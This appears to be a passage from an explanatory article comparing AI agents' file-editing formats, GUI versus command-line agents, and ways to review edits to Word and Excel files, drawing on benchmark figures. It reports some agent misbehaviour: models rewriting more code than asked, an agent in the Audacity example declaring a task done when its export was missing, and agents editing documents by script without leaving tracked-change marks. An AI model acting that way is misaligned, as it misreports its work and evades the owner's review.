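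To rewrite the whole file, the model writes out every line again with the new number in place. It doesn't have to locate anything, so the harness can always apply the edit. But the model has to copy all the other lines correctly. If it leaves out the tax setting, the harness saves the file without it.

A unified diff is much shorter:

```
@@ -15 +15 @@
-  minimum_order_amount: 50
+  minimum_order_amount: 40
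```

Here the model has to write the correct line number before it writes the lines the number refers to. If it writes 14, a harness that checks the removed line will reject the edit, because line 14 contains something else. If it writes 22, the removed line matches and the harness changes express delivery. The usual three lines of context would expose this mistake, because the titles differ.

Search and replace has no line numbers:

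```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
  minimum_order_amount: 50
=======
  minimum_order_amount: 40
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The old text must match the file exactly and occur only once. Here it occurs twice, so the model should have included the title above it. Some harnesses reject an ambiguous edit, while others change the first match, which happens to be the right one here. Under the editing model's instructions in *ChainSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, an empty search block makes the replacement the entire file, so a model that omitted the old line would reduce the shop's settings to a single line. Cheng and colleagues also note that the format can fail if the file contains the marker lines, which breaks the condition above.

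Many harnesses accept inexact quotations. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine kinds of match, from exact to very loose. One looks for a passage whose first and last lines match those of the quotation. If there are several candidates, the lines between need a similarity of only 0.3 out of 1. Loose matching lets some edits succeed that would otherwise fail, but it can overwrite text that the model never quoted.

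A model can also rewrite a whole block. In the settings file that would be lines 12 to 18, and in program code it is usually a function. A block is more likely than a single line to be unique, and copying mistakes can only affect the lines inside it. But formats that only insert or replace functions can't change imports or global constants, so *SWE-Tester* (2026) uses search and replace. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, lets the model refer to a function or class by name instead of quoting it. In Amazon's example, adding a function this way took 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 361.

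The fifth notation refers to lines by a short hash, a code computed from the line's content. The harness adds the codes when the model reads the file:

```
15:c7|  minimum_order_amount: 50
```

To replace line 15, the model then gives the tag 15:c7 and writes only the new line. If someone has changed line 15 in the meantime, its code will normally be different and the harness will reject the edit. Two hexadecimal characters allow 256 codes, so about one changed line in 256 would keep its old code by chance. The code also doesn't show whether the model chose the right line. If the model gave the valid tag for line 16 by mistake, the harness would accept the edit and delete the tax setting.

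### What the measurements show

Cheng and colleagues trained separate copies of the same open models on the same edits, with one format per copy. They then tested the copies on short Python tasks. The table shows the average percentage of attempts that passed the tests, for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters:

| Edit format | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1 | 63.9 |
| Unified diff with line numbers | 33.2 | 42.0 |
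| The same, with lines numbered in the source | 37.7 | 48.5 |
| Diff located by the surrounding text | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Whole functions | 57.3 | 64.9 |

The unified diffs did badly partly because the researchers' harness relied on the line numbers alone. It applied nearly every edit, often in the wrong place, and a program that checks code for errors found a lot of damage. An ordinary patch program would have refused many of these edits, and an agent could then have tried again. The gap should therefore be smaller in a working harness.

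The layout of the edits also matters. The 7B model scored 45.1 when it located its edits by the surrounding text but mixed old and new lines, marked with plus and minus signs. It scored 55.9 when it wrote the complete old passage followed by the complete new one, as in search and replace. Reviewers are familiar with the mixed layout, so one notation may not suit both them and the model.

The files in these tests were short, averaging 57 to 318 tokens depending on the test. On the 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, the 7B model scored 39.8 with whole files and 40.8 with whole functions, and whole functions took 16% fewer tokens. Even these files are small by the standards of most projects.

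Diff-XYZ, the test by Glukhov and colleagues, separates writing an edit from working out what to change. The model receives both the old and the new code and only has to describe the difference. The researchers then apply the description and check whether the result is exactly right:

| Model | Unified diff | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
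| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 23% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 6% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% |

The researchers ignored the line numbers wherever they could apply the edit without them, so bad counting doesn't explain this gap. Yet when they removed the numbers, GPT-4.1's score fell from 81% to 69%. They suspect that the numbers help a model keep its hunks in order, and that a diff without them differs from those in its training data. Replacing the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL, which should have been clearer, reduced GPT-4.1's score to 8%. Models seem to do much better with familiar notation than with notation that is logical but new.

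Whole files are also expensive. For 97 edits with known answers, Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, calculated how many tokens a correct answer would take in each format:

| Average tokens | Prose documents | Python functions | JavaScript functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 695 | 54 | 104 |
| Unified diff | 67 | 55 | 83 |
| Search and replace | 45 | 38 | 61 |

Rewriting a short Python function in full takes no more text than a unified diff, but rewriting the prose documents takes about ten times as much text as a diff. Search and replace takes the least text of the three, but 11 of the 97 edits went wrong because the quoted text occurred more than once and Liu's program changed the first match. No model was involved, so these failures come from the format and how the program applied it. A harness that rejected ambiguous edits would have returned an error for all 11.

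Liu also tested a fourth format, in which the model lists the ranges of lines to keep and writes only the new text. It used about as few tokens as search and replace and reproduced all 97 edits correctly. But it depends on exact line numbers. In a larger set of 482 edits, randomly shifting the ends of the ranges by at most one line reduced the share of exact results from 100% to about 15%.

The best format therefore depends on the length of the file and the size of the change, and models don't choose well without training. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick which of two formats would use fewer tokens for each task, it was right 57% of the time. A 7B model trained to make this choice was right 91% of the time.

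In everyday use, most formatting mistakes delay a correct edit rather than prevent it, because the harness reports an error and the model tries again. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents repaired real software, 93.4% of GPT-5's search-and-replace edits went through without such an error, compared with between 76% and 82% for three other models. Zhang and colleagues then had a smaller helper model read and edit the files, using the main model's plain-language description of the change. For the three weaker models, the share of successful edits rose to between 94% and 96%, but the share of repaired bugs rose by only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

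### Hashes instead of quotations

*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, 2026) popularized line hashes. Bölük, who maintains an open-source harness, compared three edit tools on 16 models. One used hashes, one used search and replace, and one used the patch format that OpenAI trains its coding models to write. For the 180 tasks, Bölük took files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and introduced one small fault into each, such as a flipped condition. The model had to restore the original.

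The patch format was the worst for nearly every model, and hashes did at least as well as search and replace for most. The most striking change was for Grok Code Fast 1, which went from 6.7% with OpenAI's format, which it had presumably had little training on, to 68.3% with hashes. For Gemini 3 Flash, hashes beat the best existing format by 5 points. The scoring compared the result with the original file, so a model that repaired the fault in a different way could fail.

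The developer nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, repeated the comparison with three models and three programming languages. There were 20 tasks per language, so each cell below combines 60 attempts:

| Solved | Search and replace | Line hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| TypeScript | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Rust | 45 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Hashes did worse in Python, possibly because indentation affects meaning there, and made little difference in the other two languages. With so few tasks, even the Python result could be chance, and the hash results came from earlier runs. nwyin also notes that Bölük's agents received automatic feedback on errors in their code, which could have interacted with the format. Model choice mattered more than format, since the best of the three models solved 90% of the tasks with search and replace and the weakest solved 62%.

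The replication didn't include OpenAI's patch format, so it doesn't test Bölük's larger finding that a model can look incompetent in a notation it hasn't learned. It's still unclear whether hashes are better than search and replace. Hashes are useful either way because they protect against overwriting a line that someone has just changed, though a harness can get much the same protection by requiring an exact quotation.

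nwyin also looked at why search and replace failed. In 20 failed edits, about 11 quotations were invented, about 8 wrongly included line numbers, and only one had a stray space. The harness could forgive differences in spacing, but this never rescued an edit. If that is typical, elaborate loose matching adds risk for little benefit with these models.

### Older tests and newer models

The edit format used to matter much more. Aider, an open-source coding assistant for the terminal, published some of the first comparisons in 2023. Its *GPT code editing benchmarks* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 133 Python exercises, and returning the whole file was the most reliable method. When asked to use a shorter format, GPT-3.5 sometimes quoted the entire old file and then the entire new one, so the output was no shorter.

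Aider's later test, *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, addressed a different fault. When reorganising large files, GPT-4 Turbo often replaced code with a comment such as "add logic here". Switching from search and replace to unified diffs raised its score from 20% to 61%. Search and replace did better in Diff-XYZ, but the two results may not conflict, because Aider left out the line numbers and applied each hunk as a search and replace anyway. Much of the gain also came from the model writing out the code in full. Aider needed very forgiving matching, and turning it off in its experiments produced nine times as many editing errors.

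In 2024, models had trouble returning code inside JSON, which requires escaping every quotation mark and line break. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, reports Aider's figures for four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, passed 60.5% of the tasks when it returned plain text and 54.1% when it returned JSON.

The results on small or older models apply only partly to current ones. Formatting errors have become rarer as models improve, and some current models hardly need a special edit format. The post on Bash reports, without giving figures, that a harness with only a command line and an image viewer did as well as or better than one with separate tools for reading and editing files. Line numbers and repeated text can still cause errors for any model, because the difficulty depends on the file as well as on the model's skill. Published comparisons of formats seem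 to stop at models from early 2026, so the current size of the differences is unknown.

Newer models can be worse than older ones at unfamiliar formats. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes an example in Pi, the open-source agent on which Bölük's harness is based. Pi's editing tool accepts a list of old and new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as "requireUnique", and Pi rejected the edit even though the texts were correct. Older Claude models didn't do this. Opus 4.8 failed this way about 20% of the time when Ronacher continued one user's session, but never on a simple new request.

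Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its models in its own harness, Claude Code, which uses a simpler format and silently drops unknown fields. If so, training would not have corrected the models' habit of adding such fields. This is a guess, since Anthropic hasn't published how it trains them, but it fits Bölük's results with OpenAI's format. A strict mode, which prevents the model from producing fields outside the permitted list, removed the fault in Ronacher's tests. *edit*, the documentation for Bölük's tool, also describes a formal grammar that can restrict the model's output in this way. Such restrictions guarantee only that an edit is well formed.

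*Better Models* (Willison, 2026), a comment on Ronacher's post, asks whether independent harnesses should offer several edit tools and use whichever suits the chosen model. On this evidence they probably should. Reviewers wouldn't notice the difference, because the harness can compute the same kind of diff whichever tool the model uses.

### Changes that nobody asked for

For reviewers, the main danger of whole-file rewriting is that the model can change any line. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage builds up. They gave 19 models real text documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and music notation, and had them return the complete modified files. Each task was paired with its reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order.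 A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger.

After 20 such edits, the three best models' scores for preserving content had fallen by an average of 25%. After the first two edits, they had fallen by only about 5%, which is easy to overlook. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it.

These tasks were much harder than changing one number, so some of the losses must come from misunderstanding the task rather than from retyping. Laban and colleagues also found that four models did slightly worse when given tools for reading and writing files and running code. But the models mostly used the tools to write out whole files again, so this result isn't evidence against targeted edits.

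A narrower format prevents accidental changes outside the quoted passage, but the model can still decide to change more than it should. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted known faults into 400 correct programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair, and models often rewrote more than that. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, models such as GPT-5.1-Codex passed over 76% of the tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when they were told to change as little as possible. The evidence on such instructions is mixed. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, asking the model to preserve the original reduced unnecessary changes, as did further training, and neither made the repairs less correct.

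The extra changes often work, so tests don't catch them. The reviewer still has to read them, and the usual advice tells authors not to mix unrelated changes. For long files, a harness should therefore prefer a format that changes only part of the file, and reject ambiguous matches instead of guessing.

The diff that people review should always come from comparing the files before and after the edit. The model's own search-and-replace block looks much like a diff, but if the harness had applied the block above to the wrong section, the block would still show 50 becoming 40, as the owner asked. Only a diff computed from the files would show the title "Express delivery" above the change. It would also show anything the model altered while retyping the rest. The owner asked for one new number, so replacing more than one line is reason enough to send the change back.

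## What does an agent lose by working through text instead of the screen?

Search and replace, line hashes and the other edit formats help only if the agent can open the file as text. A lot of office and design work happens in programs that store data in their own formats and are designed to be used with a mouse. An agent that can use only text commands may do this work worse than a GUI agent, or not be able to do it at all.

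### One task by two routes

In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on desktop tasks. In one, the agent starts with an empty project open in Audacity, a free audio editor, and has to add three tracks named Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order, then save the project.

A GUI agent opens the Tracks menu, chooses Add New and then Mono Track, and repeats this for the other two tracks. It then opens the small menu on each track, chooses "Name...", types the name and presses Enter, and saves with Ctrl+S once all three are named. This takes about twenty clicks and keystrokes, and the agent has to find each target in a screenshot. It can rename the wrong track, leave a dialog open or stop before saving.

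A CLI agent first looks up which commands it has for Audacity. If one of them adds a named track, the agent may need only four commands, three to add the tracks and one to save. If none does, it may be unable to finish the task, however good the model is.

Graphical programs also fill in details that a command may leave to the agent. In FreeCAD, a free design program, agents had to add a sphere and change its label to "Planet". When someone does this on screen, FreeCAD gives the object the internal name "Sphere", and the person changes only the label. The CLI agent used "Planet" as the internal name too, and failed every check for an object named "Sphere". The drawing would have looked right to a person, but a script that relied on the usual name would have broken.

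What appears on the screen can mislead a GUI agent. In another Audacity task, the agent created three labels at the right times, went through an export dialog and declared the task done without checking for the exported file, which didn't exist.

### When text was clearly ahead

De Masi's case for the terminal rests partly on two influential systems from 2024 whose results seemed to favor text. SWE-agent gave a model purpose-built commands for searching and editing code, and CodeAct let a model act by writing and running Python.

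At the time, the screen was a poor alternative to text for agents. In the original study of OSWorld, a test with 369 desktop tasks, the best agent completed fewer than 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). A year later, *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) tested agents that wrote software by looking at a code editor and clicking in it. The agents did much better once they could call the editor's tools directly. On screen, they had trouble locating things and overlooked built-in tools that would have made some tasks trivial.

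Agents have since become far better with screens. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a revised version of the test in August 2026, without a separate channel for running code. Epoch AI found that much of OSWorld needs little or no use of a graphical interface, so the score may overstate the model's skill with the mouse, but agents can now use a screen.

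### The same tasks through both interfaces

Scores from separate tests can't show which interface is better, because the tasks and scoring also differ. Zhou and colleagues therefore used one set of 440 tasks in 18 applications. GUI and CLI agents received the same instructions and starting files, and the same programs checked their results. GUI agents could use only the mouse and keyboard and weren't allowed to open a terminal. CLI agents used the command sets that Yang and colleagues built in CLI-Anything.

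The best GUI agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best CLI agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 48.2%. The last column of the table shows the same CLI agent after the researchers filled gaps in its commands. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of work | Tasks | GUI agent | CLI agent | CLI agent with added commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47% | 55% | 67% |
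| Audio | 49 | 73% | 43% | 82% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 43% | 22% | 82% |
| Technical drawing and 3D | 49 | 47% | 67% | 73% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51% | 10% | 49% |
| Documents | 39 | 51% | 64% | 56% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 61% | 61% | 87% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61% | 47% | 42% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78% | 47% | 66% |
| Video calls (Zoom) | 20 | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| Game development | 19 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
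| Web browsing | 17 | 88% | 35% | 35% |
| **All tasks** | **440** | **59.1%** | **48.2%** | **69.3%** |
| **Average time per task** | | **456 s** | **188 s** | **163 s** |

The GUI agent performed more consistently across types of work, while the CLI agent's results depended heavily on the program. The CLI agent passed 48 fewer tasks than the GUI agent overall, and 17 fewer in the graphics debugger RenderDoc alone.

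Text worked surprisingly well in visual design. One task asked for a Draw.io diagram with four pages of named boxes, some of them connected. Every CLI agent passed by creating the pages and boxes directly with commands. Every GUI agent failed, and in the runs the paper describes, they ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. But the checks in this task concern the diagram's structure, and an agent that also had to make the diagram look good would probably gain less from commands.

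The overall comparison is between two different models, and this hides a larger gap. Zhou and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5 on the screen, and the three models they tested both ways did far worse with commands:

| Model | GUI | CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands, so a better model can partly make up for a poor command set.

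### Why the agents failed

Zhou and colleagues took the best agent of each kind and sorted 80 of its failures by main cause. For the CLI agent, 75 came from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. In one FreeCAD task, the agent had to relabel four objects in a saved drawing. The available tool tried to read the drawing as a file in its own project format and crashed. The agent found no other command that would work and gave up. The other five failures were wrong guesses about defaults, as with the sphere.

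The GUI agent failed 49 times because it got the procedure wrong, for instance by skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. The other 31 times, it couldn't find the right menu or setting.

Step-by-step directions hardly improved GPT-5.4's pass rate. When the researchers rewrote 176 tasks to spell out the menus, buttons and order of steps, the model finished about a fifth faster but passed only one more task (60.2% instead of 59.7%). Its main difficulty seems to have been completing a long series of clicks without a mistake.

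### What the ban on editing files leaves out

To find out how much improving the commands would help, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the command sets with the programs that check the results. The commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the available checks. GPT-5.5 then repaired old commands and wrote new ones until they could satisfy every check, and the success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

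Zhou and colleagues treat 69.3% as an upper bound on the benefit of a more complete command set. The added commands were written with knowledge of the test tasks, so they would probably cover less of what new tasks need. Even with them, the agent did no better on spreadsheets or web browsing, so missing commands can't be the whole explanation there.

These figures don't measure how well agents write text artifacts. Zhou and colleagues wanted to compare two interfaces without also measuring coding skill, so they told CLI agents not to change files directly with an editor or a script, and to declare a task infeasible if no command could do it. But one Zoom task was to change a few named settings in a plain text file. An ordinary coding agent would edit those lines, and a person could review the diff. In the study, the CLI agent needed a special command, and the GUI agent, which had to find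 the settings in Zoom's menus, failed.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, did let the CLI agent edit files and run scripts. They compared it with GUI agents on 343 tasks in 14 applications that suit both interfaces:

| Agent | Tasks passed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GUI | 75.2% | 288 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GUI | 73.0% | 622 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, CLI | 67.2% | 141 s |

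The CLI agent passed about 20 fewer tasks than a screen agent running the same Claude model, a gap small enough that it could be chance. It was more than four times as fast as that screen agent and about twice as fast as one running GPT-5.4.

Zhou and colleagues started from the same collection of tasks, and Sonnet scored 24 points lower with commands than on the screen. The two selections differ, and Wei and colleagues had removed applications that don't suit a terminal. Even so, the freedom to write files and scripts probably explains much of why the gap was 24 points in one test and 6 in the other.

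Both tests favour work that a program can check. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that required visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the intended boxes. An agent that can't see its result would presumably struggle most with tasks like these.

### Programs without a usable text interface

These comparisons leave out programs that an agent can reach only through the screen. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples old business software in finance and healthcare, industrial control systems and many closed-source applications. It cites an estimate that 60% to 80% of company workflows are accessible only through graphical interfaces, but the estimate comes from a 2018 paper, so it is weak evidence about current workflows. Still, the tests rely heavily on open-source programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP, which are unusually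 easy to control with scripts.

Xie and Chen (2026), in *ASIL*, accept that an agent working through text can't use a function if no program offering it has readable files, scripts, commands or an online service. They argue that for most common functions, at least one program has one of these. That helps someone who wants to cut a video and doesn't mind which editor they use, but not a hospital that keeps its records in one particular system.

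Developers can sometimes add a text interface to an existing program. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 desktop applications in *CUA-Universe*. They used the commands a program already had, built simpler commands on top of its scripting language, and had a coding agent write new ones where these weren't enough. Yang and colleagues add a safeguard in *CLI-Anything*. Their commands have the real program produce the final file, and the GIMP command reports an error if no file appears.

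Coding agents can do this kind of work quickly. Xie and Chen had GPT-5.4 turn a 97-line description of Gitea, a code-hosting service, into a working interface in 25 seconds. But the interface offered only one view and two actions, and a person had to review the description first. Zhou and colleagues' experiment also suggests that agents can write missing commands once they know what is missing. Without the checking programs, someone would have to find the gaps through use.

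A complete text interface can still be hard to use. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, agents scored 28 to 38 points higher with Xie and Chen's simplified actions than with LibreOffice's own programming interface, which covers far more functions. In Draw.io, agents did no better with the simplified actions than with an existing interface made for agents.

Xie and Chen's comparison with the screen is less informative. GPT-5.4 passed 81.6% of 380 tasks through text and only 6.6% through the screen. The same model passed 59% and 75% of tasks through the screen in the other two comparisons, so the tasks or the set-up here must have been much harder for GUI agents. A smaller concern is that the text agents received hints about what the checks would look for, although in a small trial the hints only raised the score from 26 to 29 out of 30.

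### Agents that use both

An agent can also switch between commands and the screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends using commands when they can do the task and the agent has permission to run them, and using the screen otherwise. Claude Code already follows a similar order of preference.

Access to both interfaces doesn't help automatically. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCUA*, gave four existing agents a command line in addition to the screen, and all four did worse on OSWorld, by 2.5 to 11.5 points. One of them used the command line for only 0.15% of its steps. Chen and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in two versions with comparable data:

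| Qwen3.5-9B | Tasks passed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, screen only | 38.8% | 31.6 |
| Untrained, screen and commands | 18.4% | 22.1 |
| Trained, screen only | 50.4% | 22.1 |
| Trained, screen and commands | 53.6% | 14.0 |

Part of the training rewarded the model for using commands on tasks where they had clearly helped in trial runs, and for avoiding them on other tasks. Most of the improvement came from the training itself, since the screen-only version gained 11.6 points. Commands added another 3.2 points and cut the number of steps by more than a third. Shi and colleagues report a gain of 16.8 points over screen-only work for a model of the same size, but that figure probably includes the effect of training. Larger models may need less practice, though simply adding a command line also hurt agents with about 30 billion parameters.

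### What a restriction to text costs now

The newest results come from agents that work mainly through text but can still look at the screen. In *CUAWright*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a terminal as their only tool. The agent can write files and scripts, gets a screenshot only if it requests one, and can click the mouse by typing a command. They tested it on 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

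| Model and harness | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, official result | 13.9% | 47.5% | $16.10 |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 25.7% | 63.2% | $10.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, official result | 27.3% | 62.7% | $13.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CUAWright | 27.6% | 67.9% | $4.40 |

The terminal nearly doubled the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed. It made almost no difference to the share the newer model completed, but still cut the cost by more than half, even at the prices before a discount in August. Some of the benefit comes from having a place to keep notes and scripts. When Lu and colleagues took that away from GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed only 15.5% of the tasks, well below the official result.

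Other evidence suggests that the choice of interface matters less for strong models. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built a graphical and a text interface with the same operations for each of four tests: finding a route through a 3D scene, navigating with help from a guide, marking objects in a 3D scan, and marking objects in a video. With the same model, scores through the two interfaces were within four points of each other, and each interface was ahead in two tests. These tasks are very different from office work, and the researchers built the text interface to match the graphical one, so it had no missing commands. The result suggests that an agent loses little by working through text when the text commands are complete.

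Aggarwal and Welleck also cite earlier work on ordinary software. In their own research, the gap between screen-only agents and agents with direct access to tools narrowed over successive generations of Claude. In a test by NeoCognition, the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through programming interfaces.

For code, settings and other work that is already text, working only through text probably saves time without lowering the agent's success rate. For diagrams, 3D models and office files, the effect depends on whether the agent may write its own scripts. If it may, the measured drop in success rate is a few points at most, and the work goes two to four times as fast. If the agent is limited to a fixed set of commands, the drop can be tens of points, as it was in RenderDoc.

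Web browsing shows how much this freedom matters. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the CLI agent passed 6 of 17 browser tasks and the GUI agent passed 15. CUAWright's agent writes code that controls the browser. With GPT-5.4, it completed 88.1% of 300 tasks on real websites, compared with 83.4% for the same model using screenshots and clicks. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the CLI agent's weak result seems to come from its command set rather than from working through text.

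How much an agent loses by working through text is least certain for work that someone has to judge by eye. Xie and Chen gave their text agent a screenshot at every step on 44 tasks in GIMP, and its average score barely changed, from 44.1 to 43.7. They suspect that the agent lacked suitable commands for acting on what it saw. If so, screenshots alone are not enough for a text agent to do visual work well.

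An agent restricted to text can't do a task at all if the program has no text interface. This loss has grown as GUI agents have improved, since they failed almost nine times out of ten in 2024 and some now usually succeed. Better command sets reduce the number of programs that agents can only use through the screen, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly.

The shop's administration screen is a web page, so an agent could probably change the delivery threshold with a short script that the owner could read before it ran.

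## Can documents, spreadsheets and drawings be reviewed as text?

An agent can use a script to edit a Word or Excel file without opening either program. Reviewing the edit is harder, because Git by default reports only that the two files differ. Both formats contain readable text, which reviewers can extract in several ways, but each way loses some information.

### Inside a Word or Excel file

A Word file is a ZIP archive, so anyone can look inside by changing its extension from .docx to .zip. According to the Library of Congress' *DOCX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500*, the main text is in an XML file called document.xml, while headers, footers, styles and document properties are in separate XML files. XML puts content between named tags.

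Compressed data has no lines to compare. Unpacking the archive helps less than one might hope, because Word divides each paragraph into runs, which are pieces of text with the same formatting. Suppose the online shop's delivery terms contain the phrase "Free delivery from 40 euros" in a single run, and an agent makes the number bold. The one run becomes three (slightly simplified here):

```
<w:r><w:t>Free delivery from </w:t></w:r>
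<w:r><w:rPr><w:b/></w:rPr><w:t>40</w:t></w:r>
<w:r><w:t> euros</w:t></w:r>
```

The wording is the same, but a script that searches the XML for "from 40 euros" no longer finds it. Word also tends to write the whole document on one or two very long lines, so a line diff marks everything as changed.

In an Excel file, one edit can affect several places. The Library of Congress' *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500* explains that a cell can hold both a formula and the result of its last calculation, so changing one price also changes the stored result of every formula that depends on it. Excel usually keeps text in a separate shared list, and the cell holds only a reference to an entry there. Microsoft says developers can rename and move the parts inside a Word file's archive as long as they update the links between them. Two files can therefore look identical in Word but differ almost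 everywhere when a tool compares their archives.

### Tracked changes

Lawyers and editors were reviewing changes in Word long before agents existed. With tracked changes on, Word keeps the old text in the file, marked as deleted, next to the new text, marked as inserted. If an agent lowers the threshold in the delivery terms, the file contains something like this:

```
<w:r><w:t>Free delivery from </w:t></w:r>
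<w:del w:id="1" w:author="Shop agent" w:date="2026-12-01T09:00:00Z">
  <w:r><w:delText>50</w:delText></w:r>
</w:del>
<w:ins w:id="2" w:author="Shop agent" w:date="2026-12-01T09:00:00Z">
  <w:r><w:t>40</w:t></w:r>
</w:ins>
<w:r><w:t> euros</w:t></w:r>
```

On screen, the owner sees a crossed-out 50 and a highlighted 40, and can accept or reject each. According to docx4java's *Revisions*, which reproduces the file standard's explanation, the marks can also cover moved text and formatting changes. The file stores the earlier formatting, so a reviewer can see that someone made a number bold.

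Claude for Word, Anthropic's add-in for editing documents inside Word, uses Word's tracked changes. Anthropic says that in suggested edits mode, every edit becomes a tracked revision that the user can accept or reject separately. Claude can also work through the comments in a document, edit the text each one refers to, and reply with what it changed. The reply is only Claude's account of the edit, but the reader can check it against the revision beside it. This suits office workers, most of whom already know how to use tracked changes and don't need to learn the terminology of code diffs.

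Anthropic calls the result "a clear audit trail", which is true only if the agent marks all its edits. Software computes a diff by comparing two files, but the program that makes an edit writes its own revision marks. An agent that edits document.xml with a script can replace the 50 without leaving a mark, and an owner who reads only the marks won't notice. A mark's author and date are optional, and the author's name is text that any program can fill in. Accepting a revision removes its mark, and Microsoft's *Accept all revisions in a word processing document* includes a short program that does this in bulk.

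An agent could also do this by accident. Microsoft's *Accepting Revisions in Open XML WordprocessingML Documents* calls revision marks "one of the more complex areas of the standard" and suggests accepting them all before processing the text. It describes doing this in a temporary copy. An agent that did the same in the original file and then saved it would accept suggestions that the owner had not yet decided on.

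Fortunately, unmarked edits are easy to detect if the owner has kept the original. Rejecting every new revision should bring back the old document:

Reject(new version) = old version

Any remaining difference is a change the agent didn't mark. Word's Compare command can also find these changes, since it takes two saved versions and marks the differences itself. Both checks need a copy of the original that the agent couldn't alter.

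### Converting to text and generating from text

A reviewer can also convert both versions to plain text and compare the results, which Git can do automatically. *git difftool and binary files* (ten0s, 2020) shows a setup of a few lines that converts Word files to plain text and Excel files to CSV, a text format with one table row per line. The owner then gets an ordinary diff of the delivery terms, in which a new paragraph appears as added text.

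The conversion drops formatting, so the bold 40 would look the same as before. Some converters, including the one in the Git handbook, also put each paragraph on one line. Changing a single word then makes the whole paragraph appear as removed and added, although Git has an option that marks individual words instead. The diff is only for reading and can't be applied to the original file, according to Git's manual. Each person also sets up the converter on their own computer, so a colleague who hasn't done so sees only that the files differ.

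The other approach is to keep the document as text and generate the Word file from it. Many people use Markdown, a notation in which a # starts a heading and asterisks mark emphasis. The agent edits the Markdown, the owner reviews a clean diff, and a converter produces the Word file for everyone else.

This works badly once someone edits the Word copy. If the shop's lawyer corrects a clause there, someone has to copy the correction into the Markdown, or it will be missing from the next generated file. Converting the Word file back automatically is unreliable. Even between Word's format and OpenDocument, the main rival format for office files, the Library of Congress warns against expecting an identical document after converting there and back, and it lists tracked changes among the features that cause trouble. Generating documents therefore works best for texts that most people only read,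 such as manuals and reports. A contract that two sides edit in turn should probably stay in Word.

### A total that is one row short

Spreadsheets are harder to review than documents because most of their logic is out of sight. Suppose the owner keeps a workbook of postage costs for free deliveries and asks an agent to replace October's figures with November's. The agent rebuilds the table and makes one mistake in the total:

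| Cell | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| B2, Austria | 412 | 437 |
| B3, Belgium | 268 | 251 |
| B4, France | 655 | 702 |
| B5, Germany | 1,840 | 1,915 |
| B6, Spain | 391 | 408 |
| B7, Sweden | 174 | 186 |
| B8, total on screen | 3,740 | 3,713 |
| B8, formula behind it | =SUM(B2:B7) | =SUM(B2:B6) |

The new formula leaves out Sweden. The correct total is 3,899 euros, which is 159 more than October's, but the total on screen is 27 less than October's. Few people would question such a small change, though a careful reader might wonder how the total could fall when five of the six countries became more expensive.

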